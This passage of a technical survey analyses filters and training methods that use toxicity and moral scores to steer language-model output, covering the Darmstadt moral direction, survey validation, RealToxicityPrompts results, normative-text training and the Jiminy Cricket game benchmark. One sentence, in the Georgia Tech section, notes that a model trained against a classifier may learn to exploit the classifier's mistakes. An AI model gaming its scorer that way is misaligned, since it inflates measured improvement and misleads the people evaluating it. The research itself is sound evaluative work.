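Because a hidden Markov model is simple, it keeps only a rough record of the preceding text. In one of Yidou-Weng and colleagues' examples, the plain hidden Markov model predicts almost the same next words after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one", while a good language model would predict "season" or "game" for the coach. They improve on this by estimating the current hidden state from the base model's internal representation of the text, and using the hidden Markov model only to predict what follows. They report that decoding takes 14% longer.

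This kind of lookahead still uses a crude scorer. A classifier with one factor per token gives "kill" the same weight before "time" as before "people". Token filters use a sophisticated score but don't look ahead. TRACE sums exactly over every possible continuation, but it does so under a simplified model and with a score that ignores word order. How much each weakness matters for real text is an empirical question.

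### Fluency and diversity

The total KL divergence for a continuation is the sum of the average divergences at each step. A token filter that removed half the probability at every one of 20 steps would therefore produce a divergence of 13.9 nats, while rejection sampling that discarded half of all complete continuations would produce 0.69. The actual figure for token filters is far lower, because most steps in real writing offer few objectionable words. By this calculation, token filters should do damage in passages where many candidate words score badly at several steps in a row.

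A lower divergence does not guarantee a lower perplexity. When the base model scores filtered text, the average surprise per token is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the filtered distribution. In the wallet example the perplexity is 4.1 for the base model, 5.1 after the filter and 5.7 after reweighting. The filter looks more fluent, although it moved twice as far from the base model, because it has narrowed the choice to fewer words. A comparison that reports only the perplexity of the output therefore favours methods that reduce variety.

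In theory, filtering can make text either more or less varied. In the wallet example, entropy fell from 1.42 to 0.94. But if one insult has probability 0.90 after a prompt and ten harmless words have 0.01 each, removing the insult raises the entropy from 0.56 to 2.30, because all the probability is now split evenly among the ten words. Perplexity under the base model rises from 1.7 to 100. Distinct-n would probably improve on such a prompt even though the writing got worse.

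Testing a filtered model on human-written text, as Gehman and colleagues did with their detoxified models, can also miss serious losses. Welbl and colleagues proved that rejection sampling with a minimum acceptance probability of $\epsilon$ raises the average surprise per token on a document of $n$ tokens by at most $\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 0.018 nats, which raises perplexity by less than 2%, even if the filter would almost never let that document through. KL divergence can also stay small when a filter removes a rare subject. Deleting every continuation about a topic that comes up 1% of the time gives a divergence of 0.01 nats.

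The formulas also don't account for errors in the score. If a classifier mistakes some kind of insult for harmless text, all of these methods make that insult more common relative to insults the classifier recognises, and with best-of-$n$ the effect gets stronger as $n$ grows. How often this happens depends on the scorer and the model, and measuring it requires a second scorer or human readers.

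## Moral scores compared with people's judgements

A moral score should agree at least roughly with people's judgements before anyone uses it to remove words. Most of the evidence on this comes from a research group in Darmstadt, Germany, and from later work that reused its method. The group built two scores, checking the first against lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and the second against people's answers to questions such as "Should I steal money?"

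### The question-and-answer score

Both scores start from a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a sentence. The network is trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar lists. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how alike the sentences are. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

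Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns any sentence into 512 numbers. They embedded a question $q$, such as "Should I murder people?", and two opposite answers, "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The score is the difference between the two similarities:

$$\text{score}(q)=\cos(a_{\text{yes}},q)-\cos(a_{\text{no}},q)$$

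The idea is that a question should lie closer to the answer that fits it. Because wording affects the result, the researchers put each action into ten question forms, from "Is it okay to …?" to "Is it exemplary to …?", and averaged the scores.

Scaling every arrow to length 1, marked here with a hat, turns the formula into

$$\text{score}(q)=\hat q\cdot(\hat a_{\text{yes}}-\hat a_{\text{no}})$$

So each question form measures how far a question lies along a fixed line from a stock "no" reply to a stock "yes" reply, and that line may have little to do with morality. Seven of the ten forms use the same two replies, "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not".

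The first test of the score used computed word associations instead of people's judgements. Jentzsch and colleagues measured how close each of about 20,000 verbs lay to a list of positive words, such as "rainbow", "vacation" and "diploma", and a list of negative ones, such as "cancer", "poverty" and "vomit". Both lists came from psychology experiments on attitudes. The 50 verbs at each end became the "Dos" and "Don'ts". *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), an extended paper with the same main title, reports a correlation of 0.73 between these word associations and the question-and-answer scores. Both measures are computed, and the word associations measure pleasantness.

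The 2020 paper reports several scores that conflict with people's judgements. "Eat animal products" scored -0.061, below "kill people" at -0.047, and "go to church" scored -0.040, below "torture prisoners" at 0.003. "Eat meat" and "be vegetarian" were both among the 25 worst actions. Kind words could also outweigh a cruel verb. "Harm people" scored -0.058, but "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people" scored 0.019. A filter with this weakness would pass a threat that described the victim warmly enough.

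The group also retrained the encoder on old books, newspapers and religious texts, and interpreted changes in its scores as changes in people's morals. After retraining on books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" ranked among the five best actions and "drink water" among the five worst. These rankings look more like noise than evidence of moral views at the time.

### Building the moral direction

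The second score uses a line derived from the verbs' embeddings. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) switched to sentence embeddings from BERT, a language model trained mainly on Wikipedia and books. The correlation between the question-and-answer score and the word associations rose from 0.73 to 0.88. They also found that BERT's embeddings of good and bad verbs separated along a single axis. The later paper by Schramowski and colleagues, which introduced the moral token filter, develops this axis into the moral direction and tests it against people's judgements.

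The construction starts with a list of verbs. The main text counts 54 of them, though the supplement lists 64. Some are clearly good ("thank", "comfort"), some clearly bad ("murder", "slander") and some neutral ("go", "talk"). The good and bad ones come from the earlier Dos and Don'ts. The program puts each verb $v$ into the same ten question forms $T_1,\dots,T_{10}$ and averages the embeddings $E$, so that differences in phrasing mostly cancel:

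$$e_v=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}E(T_j(v))$$

Next comes principal component analysis, or PCA, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of points varies most. With $\bar e$ for the average over all verbs, the first principal component is the direction $m$ of length 1 that captures the most variation:

$$m=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\sum_v\big(w\cdot(e_v-\bar e)\big)^2$$

This $m$ is the moral direction. To score a new phrase, the program embeds it, measures how far it lies along $m$, and divides by the largest absolute value in the test set. "Kill people" has that largest value, so it scores exactly -1.

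In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers. With the average subtracted, "kill" is at (-3, 1), "steal" at (-3, -1), "thank" at (3, 1) and "help" at (3, -1). The first number accounts for 90% of the variation, so $m$ is the first axis and the second number doesn't affect the score. A new phrase at (1, 2) would score 1/3.

Nothing in this procedure mentions right or wrong. PCA finds the largest difference, whatever it is, and doesn't indicate which end is the good one. The morality comes in with the choice of verbs. To test how much that choice matters, Schramowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random sets of 64 common English verbs. The resulting scores correlated with people's answers at 0.64, 0.60 and -0.01, compared with 0.78 for the chosen verbs. The first component accounted for 14.73% of the variance on average with random verbs and 25.64% with the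 chosen ones. (The paper calls 25.64% "the majority of variance", but it is about a quarter.)

Other checks were more favourable. A second set of Dos and Don'ts that shared no verbs with the first produced almost the same direction (correlation 0.92). The second and third components were almost uncorrelated with people's answers. BERT's embedding space seems to contain a stable axis between verbs like "murder" and verbs like "thank". It is less clear that the axis is moral, because the verbs at its two ends came from a search for pleasant and unpleasant associations. Most wrong acts are also unpleasant to read about, so a measure of pleasantness would do well on most of the same tests.

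### The two surveys

In the first survey, 29 students in Darmstadt answered 117 yes-or-no questions, with five seconds for each. Twenty-three questions used a verb alone ("Should I kill?"), 82 added some context ("Should I kill time?"), and 12 used "be", "become" or "have". Context changed the students' answers significantly, so a score based only on the verb could not have matched them. In the second survey, 234 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk answered the same questions. They came from ten countries, but about 90% lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom, the United States or Canada.

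Schramowski and colleagues converted the share of "yes" answers to a scale from -1 (everyone says no) to 1 (everyone says yes). The moral direction's scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online group's at 0.79. The scores therefore account for a little over 60% of the variation in each group's answers (the square of the correlation).

Some of the individual phrases show where the rest goes:

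| Phrase | Moral direction | Students | Online group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | -1.0 | -1.0 | -0.8 |
| Stealing money | -0.7 | -1.0 | -0.6 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | -0.7 | -0.7 | 0.0 |
| Eating meat | -0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The score handles "killing time" well, since a score based only on violent words would have put it near the bottom. Its result for "eating meat" is far from the online group's judgement, as 90% of them said yes, though the students were evenly split. The mismatch for "having savings", which scored low, is partly due to the survey's wording. "Should I have savings?" is a request for financial advice, and most people would say yes without thinking that savings are virtuous. The wording doesn't explain the mismatch for "helping old people".

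People also disagree with each other, so it is fair to compare the moral direction's correlation with each group to the correlation between the two groups. The paper gives all three scores for 26 phrases. On those, the moral direction correlates at 0.90 with the students and 0.85 with the online group, while the two groups correlate at 0.95 with each other. The moral direction falls short even though these phrases are easier than the full set of questions, on which its correlations are lower.

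The surveys also have weaknesses. The share of "yes" answers measures how widely people agree, not how wrong they think something is. Every student said no both to stealing money and to killing people, so both got -1.0. The online group gave "harming people" the same -0.6 as "stealing money". These answers can't confirm that a score is right to rank murder as worse than theft, which matters if a filter should block the worst text first. About one in ten online participants said yes to "killing people", giving it a score of -0.8, even after the researchers had removed 48 of the original 282 participants for failing control questions or giving mostly the same answer. Some careless answers therefore probably remain.

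The second survey also reused the first survey's questions, and nearly all the verbs in those questions, such as "greet", "help", "steal" and "kill", were among those used to define the direction. PCA never used the survey answers, so the comparison is still fair, but it doesn't show how well the score handles unfamiliar verbs.

Simply asking a larger model may work as well. Schramowski and colleagues gave GPT-3 two example questions with their answers, then asked it the remaining questions. Its yes-or-no answers matched the survey majority 86% of the time, compared with 54% for a random baseline.

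### Choosing between two sentences

The next test used full sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021 in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*. Schramowski and colleagues took 966 pairs in which a small change makes an acceptable sentence unacceptable. In one pair, the narrator shoots a gun at a paper target 100 feet away in the acceptable sentence and at a person in the unacceptable one. Without any training on the dataset, the moral direction gave the acceptable sentence the higher score in 813 of the 966 pairs (84.16%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

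This resembles the task of a token filter, which also compares texts that differ by a word or two. But a filter with a fixed threshold has to judge each text alone, which is harder. Suppose the scores of acceptable and unacceptable sentences follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. If the two sentences in a pair were unrelated, the chance of ranking them correctly would be

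$$\Phi\big(d/\sqrt2\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 84% then implies $d\approx1.42$. With the best possible threshold, the accuracy on single sentences is $\Phi(d/2)$, or 76%. The real figure is probably lower. The sentences in each pair share most of their words, so any error those words cause affects both scores and cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel when a sentence stands alone. A filter that misjudges a quarter of ordinary sentences would be hard to use.

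### Other languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the construction in five languages. They machine-translated the verbs and questions and computed a moral direction for each language twice, once with a model trained on that language alone and once with XLM-R, a multilingual model. These are the correlations with the original online survey:

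| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The method's results evidently extend beyond one English model. But the table can't show that the scores match the morals of Arabic, Czech or Chinese speakers, since the survey had no participants in China, the Czech Republic or any Arab country. A high figure for Chinese means that the Chinese scores agree with the judgements of people mostly in Brazil, India and three English-speaking countries. This agreement could even be a fault in a filter meant to follow local norms.

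The same experiments qualify the claim that language models learn this direction from ordinary text. When Hämmerl and colleagues averaged a model's word-level embeddings, most of the correlations fell sharply, to -0.13 for the English model and -0.30 for XLM-R in English. The Chinese model was an exception at 0.70. The higher correlations came after extra training on pairs of sentences, in which the model learns whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Schramowski and colleagues had also used a version of BERT with this kind of training. The training doesn't teach moral judgements directly, but learning which statements conflict may help a model separate "help" from "harm".

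Hämmerl and colleagues then scored film subtitles, which resemble language-model output more than questions like "Should I steal?" do. They compared English lines with their German or Czech translations and read the 500 pairs with the largest score differences for each combination of models. XLM-R gave "I'll strangle you!" a score of -0.62 but gave its German translation 0.90, which would pass any reasonable filter threshold. It scored the German for "pure poison" at 0.65, probably because the German word for poison is "Gift". The English line "Traitors ... like you!" got 0.72, apparently because "like you" sounds friendly. These examples come from the worst disagreements in a large collection, so they don't indicate how common such errors are.

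The last experiment used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists use to measure how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models handled negation so badly that Hämmerl and colleagues removed "not", "never" and "a lack of" from the statements and reversed the scores instead. They also reworded other statements that contained strongly negative words. Even then, no model's pattern of scores matched the average answers from any country they compared. The scores differed between languages, but not in the way people's answers did. Nobody can reword generated text this way before filtering it, so a line like "I would never hurt you" could easily get the wrong score.

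### Classifiers trained on moral judgements

The moral direction uses no human labels beyond the choice of verbs. The alternative is to collect many situations that people have judged and train a classifier on them. In its simplest form, such a classifier computes

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot E(x)+b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ so that the probabilities fit the labels. This has two advantages over PCA. The direction is the one that best separates right from wrong in the labelled examples, even if some other difference between them is larger. The offset also puts the boundary where the labellers put it, while the zero point of the moral direction depends on the mix of good and bad verbs that went in.

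The drawback is that the classifier depends on its labellers and learns what one group of people thought about one kind of situation. Several of the datasets, including ETHICS, take situations from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal quarrel and ask who was at fault. Some datasets use the forum's verdicts as labels. For others, paid crowdworkers helped create the data.

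*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, the best-known system of this type. Its developers further trained an existing language model, Unicorn, to judge moral situations. As Hämmerl and colleagues report, Talat and colleagues (2021) argued that such a model "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", even if its makers only mean to describe what people think. Talat and colleagues also pointed out that the training data sometimes confused moral questions with medical advice or with positive and negative feeling. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) examined the moral philosophy behind Delphi's answers.

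The first objection is stronger against a filter than against a system that only answers questions. A user can disagree with Delphi's answer, but someone reading filtered text never sees the words the filter removed. Schramowski and colleagues write that language models offer no view on what is actually right and shouldn't give moral advice, but using their moral score to delete words still enforces whatever norms it contains.

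Every filter enforces norms, even a list of banned swear words. But anyone can read such a list, and it covers little. A moral score covers all human conduct, and people can find out which phrases it rates as wrong only by trying them one at a time. For example, "eating meat" scores -0.6, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would reject it, contrary to the judgement of 90% of the online group.

The second objection also applies to the Darmstadt surveys, where "Should I drink water?" is a question about health and "Should I travel to Italy?" is a question about taste. A score can agree with people on hundreds of such questions without having much to do with morality.

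### From a correlation to a threshold

Adding 0.3 to every score or halving every score leaves a correlation unchanged, but either can change which phrases a filter with a fixed threshold rejects. A correlation of 0.79 therefore doesn't show where to set the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the moral direction clearly conflicts with the online group's judgements on only one of the 26 published phrases, "eating meat". With a threshold of 0.5, the strictest that Schramowski and colleagues tried, a filter would reject six of the ten phrases that the online group strongly approved of, including "having fun", "having a life partner" and "helping old people".

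The surveys also contained many extreme cases, and extreme cases raise a correlation. Most of what a language model might write next in a recipe or a football report lies between "greeting my friend" and "killing people". Suppose the relation between scores and judgements is a straight line with errors of the same size everywhere. If people's judgements of the candidate texts vary only $k$ times as much as their survey answers did, a correlation of $r$ falls to

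$$r'=\frac{kr}{\sqrt{1-r^2+k^2r^2}}$$

With $r=0.79$, this gives a correlation of 0.54 when the texts vary half as much and 0.31 when they vary a quarter as much. A moral score should therefore separate a murder from a greeting fairly reliably, but it should be much less reliable for choosing between two ordinary sentences, which is most of what a token filter does.

Survey questions also differ from the text that a filter has to judge. "Should I steal money?" is about an act the speaker might commit. Generated text mostly reports what other people did, and it may condemn the act, deny it or joke about it. "The clerk stole the money and went to prison" counts as non-normative text because it describes a theft, but few readers would want it removed from a news summary. People who answer no to "Should I steal money?" may not object to reading a crime novel, and neither survey covered that.

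## Moral-score filters tested on generated text

A moral score that agrees with survey answers may not improve what a language model writes. Four experiments from 2020 to 2022 tested such scores in practice. Schramowski and colleagues used the moral direction to filter GPT-2's next tokens. A group at Georgia Tech trained GPT-2 with a classifier of normative text, and two other groups used moral classifiers to restrain programs that play text adventures. All four reported that the output became less harmful. Schramowski and colleagues didn't measure whether their filter reduced fluency or diversity, and their comparison with rival methods was uneven. The other three groups reported that their moral scores reduced performance little or not at all, but they measured this only roughly.

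### The moral-direction filter

The filter uses BERT to score the whole text so far, including the prompt, with each candidate token added. It removes candidates that score below a threshold $\tau$ but always keeps at least five. If $A$ is the set of candidates left after top-k and nucleus sampling, and $S_\tau$ contains those that pass the threshold, GPT-2 draws its next token from

$$K=\begin{cases}S_\tau & \text{if } |S_\tau|\ge 5\\ \text{the five highest-scoring tokens in } A & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

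The filter always keeps at least five tokens, so it can let disapproved ones through even when the list of candidates is long. Because the score covers the whole text, an offensive prompt can pull every candidate below the threshold. The filter then keeps the five with the highest scores.

A simplified example shows how much the earlier text matters. If a text's score were the average of its tokens' scores, then after a 12-token prompt averaging -0.4, even a token with a perfect score of 1 would raise the text only to -0.29, so every candidate would fail at a threshold of 0. After a 12-token prompt averaging 0.2, a token scoring -1 would lower the text to 0.11 and still pass, as would a second such token right after it. BERT doesn't average like this, because each word affects how it represents the others, but one word still generally changes the embedding of a long text less than that of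 a short one.

In an example from the paper's supplement, the prompt "The men started swearing at me, called me" produced a continuation containing a racial slur, spelled with asterisks, even at the strictest threshold of 0.5.

Scoring every candidate also takes a lot of computation. With 50 candidates per step, a 20-token continuation takes $50\times20=1{,}000$ runs of BERT, compared with 20 runs of GPT-2. (Schramowski and colleagues don't give their value of $k$, so 50 is an assumption, and nucleus sampling will often leave fewer candidates.) At that rate, ten continuations for each of the benchmark's 100,000 prompts would take a billion BERT runs. BERT-large, the version they used, is nearly three times the size of the smallest GPT-2.

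The same 1,000 runs could be used to score 1,000 finished continuations, far more than best-of-$n$ sampling normally draws. Schramowski and colleagues didn't test the moral direction this way, although it would have let them score complete texts.

The filter needs no labelled examples of toxic text, and it works with any model whose next-token probabilities are available. OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only finished text at the time, so the researchers couldn't try the filter on that model.

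### Results on RealToxicityPrompts

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten continuations for each of the 100,000 prompts, plus 10,000 texts without a prompt, and scored the results with Perspective. They tried three thresholds: -0.5 to exclude strongly negative subjects such as murder and rape, 0 to exclude everything negative, including lies, and 0.5 to see whether a high threshold would push the text towards approved subjects.

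In this table, EMT is expected maximum toxicity and TP is toxicity probability. The last two rows show the strongest competing methods, PPLM and a GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic documents.

| Method | EMT, no prompt | EMT, toxic prompts | EMT, non-toxic prompts | TP, no prompt | TP, toxic prompts | TP, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, benchmark's settings | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
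| GPT-2, filter's settings, filter off | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Filter, threshold -0.5 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Filter, threshold 0 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Filter, threshold 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| PPLM | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Further pre-training | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.22 |

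The second row is the right baseline for the filter because it comes from the same program with the filter switched off. Against that baseline, a threshold of 0 reduced expected maximum toxicity by 41% on toxic prompts and 42% on non-toxic ones. Against the first row, the reductions would be 47% and 57%.

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.5 made almost no difference to text generated from prompts, though it noticeably helped with text generated without one. This is probably because the filter always keeps at least five candidates. Few ordinary sentences score above 0.5 (even "helping old people" gets only 0.1), so at that threshold the filter must usually keep just the five highest-scoring candidates. If every candidate after a prompt scores below 0, the filter keeps the same five at a threshold of 0. Some sample texts fit this explanation. For one prompt, the least toxic continuation is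 identical at both thresholds.

### Does the filter beat earlier methods?

Schramowski and colleagues conclude that their filter outperforms existing methods. They recomputed the other methods' results from the texts that Gehman and colleagues had released. This comparison needs care because the first two rows of the table describe the same model without a filter, yet the second row shows much lower toxicity on prompts.

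Schramowski and colleagues' set-up differs from the benchmark's in at least two ways. They raised $k$ in top-k sampling so that enough candidates would be left after filtering, and they drew ten continuations per prompt instead of the benchmark's usual 25. They give the higher $k$ as their reason for including their own unfiltered run. The higher $k$ seems to have made the text more toxic. On text generated without a prompt, where the number of continuations per prompt can't matter, expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.44 to 0.49 and toxicity probability from 0.31 to 0.43.

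The smaller number of continuations could account for the whole drop on prompts. However unevenly the risk is spread across prompts, toxicity probability over ten continuations must satisfy

$$1-(1-\text{TP}_{25})^{10/25}\;\le\;\text{TP}_{10}\;\le\;\text{TP}_{25}$$

The left side is the value when every prompt carries the same risk. For toxic prompts, a value of 0.87 over 25 continuations is consistent with a value between 0.56 and 0.87 over ten, and the unfiltered run scored 0.71. For non-toxic prompts, the range is 0.22 to 0.47, and the unfiltered run scored 0.29.

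Neither the paper nor its supplement describes how its authors recomputed the rival methods' results, but the recomputed figures are almost identical to the originals. For example, GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts is 0.47 instead of 0.48. Using ten continuations per prompt instead of 25 would almost certainly have lowered it by more than that. Most of the rival methods therefore seem to have been tested on 25 continuations per prompt and the filter on ten, which would have given the filter fewer chances to produce a toxic text.

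PPLM is the exception, because Gehman and colleagues also drew only ten continuations per prompt for it. With a threshold of 0, the filter had a toxicity probability of 0.31 on toxic prompts, compared with 0.49 for PPLM. PPLM's figures come from a subset of 10,000 prompts, but the gap is large, and the filter's higher $k$ probably put the filter at a disadvantage. The two methods were about equal on text generated without a prompt.

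The filter probably did better than further pre-training, but by a smaller margin on toxic prompts than the published 0.27. By the same formula, further pre-training's toxicity probability over ten continuations would lie between 0.29 and 0.58 on toxic prompts and between 0.09 and 0.22 on non-toxic ones. The filter's 0.07 on non-toxic prompts is below that range. Its 0.31 on toxic prompts is just above the low end of 0.29, which applies only in the unlikely case that every toxic prompt is equally risky.

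The same problem affects the count of very toxic text. The paper reports that GPT-2 produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.9 for 9.82% of prompts, compared with 2.62% for the further-trained model, 2.63% for PPLM and 1.17% for the filter at a threshold of 0.

Schramowski and colleagues' cleanest comparison used text generated without a prompt, with equal numbers of generations for each method. Up to about 500 generations, the filter performed much like further pre-training. In larger sets, the worst texts it let through were far less toxic. Its expected maximum toxicity never rose above 0.67, while the unfiltered models all reached higher values, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000 generations.

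### Fluency and non-normative text

Schramowski and colleagues don't measure fluency or diversity in the paper or its supplement. They report no perplexity, distinct-n or human ratings for the filtered text, so the experiment can't show whether reducing toxicity made the text less fluent or less varied. They write that the higher $k$ gives more varied continuations, but they don't test this.

The supplement does print sample continuations, and some are poor. At a threshold of 0, a prompt about male mussels that spit led to a text that repeats three times that mussels "spit out saliva" or simply "out saliva". Its distinct-2 is 0.56, whereas a text of that length with no repetition would score 0.94. Another continuation reads "If they continue, they will continue. If they persist they will continue." These examples can't settle the matter, because the supplement shows only the most and least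 toxic continuations for a few prompts, and unfiltered GPT-2 wrote clumsy sentences too. They do show why a fluency measure was needed. (Perspective gave the mussel text a score of 0.53, so it also counts as a toxic failure.)

The experiment also used an unsuitable measure for a moral filter, because Perspective misses most non-normative text that is politely worded. A filter could therefore score well on this test while letting through every calmly described crime, or it could remove all mention of crime without improving its score.

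Schramowski and colleagues also did not run the filter with a different kind of score. The moral direction may partly measure pleasantness, and a general score for pleasant language might reduce toxicity just as well. Running the same filter with a sentiment score, or with a direction built from random verbs, would have tested whether moral content helps reduce toxicity.

### Training GPT-2 to avoid non-normative text

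*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 2020) measured non-normative text directly and had people label it. The researchers used a moral classifier while training GPT-2, then generated text without a filter. This avoids two problems with the token filter, because the classifier judges only complete sentences and adds no computation after training.

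Frazier and colleagues had earlier trained the classifier on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic about a badly behaved boy and a well-behaved one. Peng and colleagues adapted it to science-fiction plot summaries and to Plotto, a catalogue of 900 plot points. It transferred badly to ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, so they collected new labels and trained a separate classifier for that collection.

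They started from the smallest GPT-2 and first trained it on one of the three collections so that it would write in that style. Then they repeatedly gave it sentences from the collection, let it write the next sentence, and had the classifier label the result. With $C(s)=1$ for a normative sentence and 0 for a non-normative one, their loss for a sentence $s$ of $n$ words is

$$L(s)=\Big(1+\rho\beta\,(1-C(s))\Big)\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell_j$$

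where $\ell_j$ is the ordinary prediction loss on word $j$, $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ shrinks by 0.05 with each round of training. Normative and neutral sentences get the ordinary loss, and non-normative ones get a larger one.

Peng and colleagues call the target words in the formula "ground truth" but don't explain where they come from. Training lowers the loss on a sentence, which makes that sentence more likely. If the target words were the model's own, the penalty would therefore teach it to repeat its non-normative sentences. The rule makes more sense if the target words come from the sentence that actually followed in the story, because a non-normative continuation would then push the model harder towards what a person wrote.

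At least three crowdworkers labelled each sentence, and the majority decided its label. The arrows show the change from before to after training with the classifier.

| Collection | Non-normative, by classifier | Non-normative, by people | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCStories | 64% → 26% | 58% → 23% | 81.1 → 83.0 |
| Plotto | 81% → 59% | 73% → 53% | 34.3 → 32.3 |
| Science fiction | 35% → 16% | 27% → 18% | 23.9 → 24.5 |

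According to the human labels, the share of non-normative sentences fell by 61%, 27% and 31%, and perplexity hardly changed. The samples were small, with about 50 sentences per model for the first two collections and 300 for science fiction. In percentage points, the falls were 36, 20 and 8, with margins of error of about 18, 19 and 7 if the sentences are treated as independent. Only the fall for everyday stories is clearly large, and the other two could be close to zero.

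On science fiction, the fall was 55% when measured by the classifier but 31% when judged by people. A model trained to score well on a classifier may learn to exploit its mistakes, which would inflate the measured improvement. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since the two measures agreed closely on the other collections.

Peng and colleagues also tried the method with a toxicity classifier, and this time the output became less fluent. They first trained one copy of GPT-2 only on toxic comments and another on an equal mix of toxic and non-toxic ones. Training with the classifier then reduced the share of sentences that people judged toxic from 57% to 31% in the first copy and from 33% to 29% in the second. Perplexity rose by 14% in the first copy and by 19% in the second, where the four-point drop in toxicity is well within the margin of error for 200 sentences.

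Peng and colleagues used both the normative classifier and a standard sentiment word list to label 600 sentences, half from the science-fiction collection and half from the trained GPT-2. The two labels matched for only 53% of the sentences, counting neutral sentiment as positive, so "normative" and "pleasant" are very different categories for this classifier. Nobody ran the same check on the moral direction's scores during generation.

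The perplexity figures don't measure the quality of the fiction. Stories need villains, so a model that avoids describing wrongdoing may write fluent sentences but dull plots. The classifier also scored each sentence without its context, so it could penalise a theft that is condemned in the next sentence.

### Moral scores in text adventures

In a text adventure, the player types short commands such as "open window", and the game displays a description of what happens. Moral scores are easier to apply to these commands than to free text, because each candidate is a complete action and a program needs to compare only a modest number of them. The game also awards points, so researchers can measure how much avoiding immoral actions lowers the player's total.

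*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built from 25 games that Infocom published in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally significant event. Each mark records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where murder is a 3 and theft is a 2. The games often reward bad behaviour. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

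The researchers started from an existing player program called CALM. A GPT-2 model proposes commands, and a second network estimates for each command $a$ in situation $c$ how many points it will eventually bring. This estimate is the Q-value, $Q(c,a)$. Hendrycks and colleagues then lowered it for commands that a moral classifier rejects:

$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-\gamma\,\mathbf 1\big[f(a)>\tau\big]$$

Here $f(a)$ is the classifier's score for how immoral the command is, and $\gamma=10$. The penalty is large enough to work as a ban. For example, if a player picks commands with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, subtracting 10 from $Q$ divides the odds of a command by about 22,000.

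The classifier was a RoBERTa language model trained on the everyday moral judgements in the ETHICS dataset. Its only input was a sentence such as "I take lantern.", without the situation, so its output couldn't depend on whether the lantern belonged to someone else.

They ran each method from five starting points in all 25 games. The immorality figure is the total seriousness of all harmful acts towards others in one playthrough, and completion is the share of available points the player earned.

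| Player | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM without a moral score | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Ban on commands above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in proportion to the score | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Deduction from the game's reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban using a pleasantness model | 2.44 | 3.96% |
| Ban using the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
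| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The ban reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss in completion. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which doesn't match its own results. It also reports improvements in 23 games, but the game-by-game figures show 22. Two games account for half of the total reduction. Immorality fell from 10.76 to 1.47 in *Starcross* and from 9.31 to 2.70 in *Moonmist*. Across the other 23 games combined, it fell by about a quarter.

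The small drop in completion is weaker evidence than it looks, because these programs earn less than 4% of the points with or without a moral score. The human experts took few unnecessary immoral actions but still accumulated 14.12 points of immorality while earning a full score, so some harmful acts seem to be necessary to finish the games. A strict ban on harmful acts would lower completion much more for a player good enough to reach the parts that require them.

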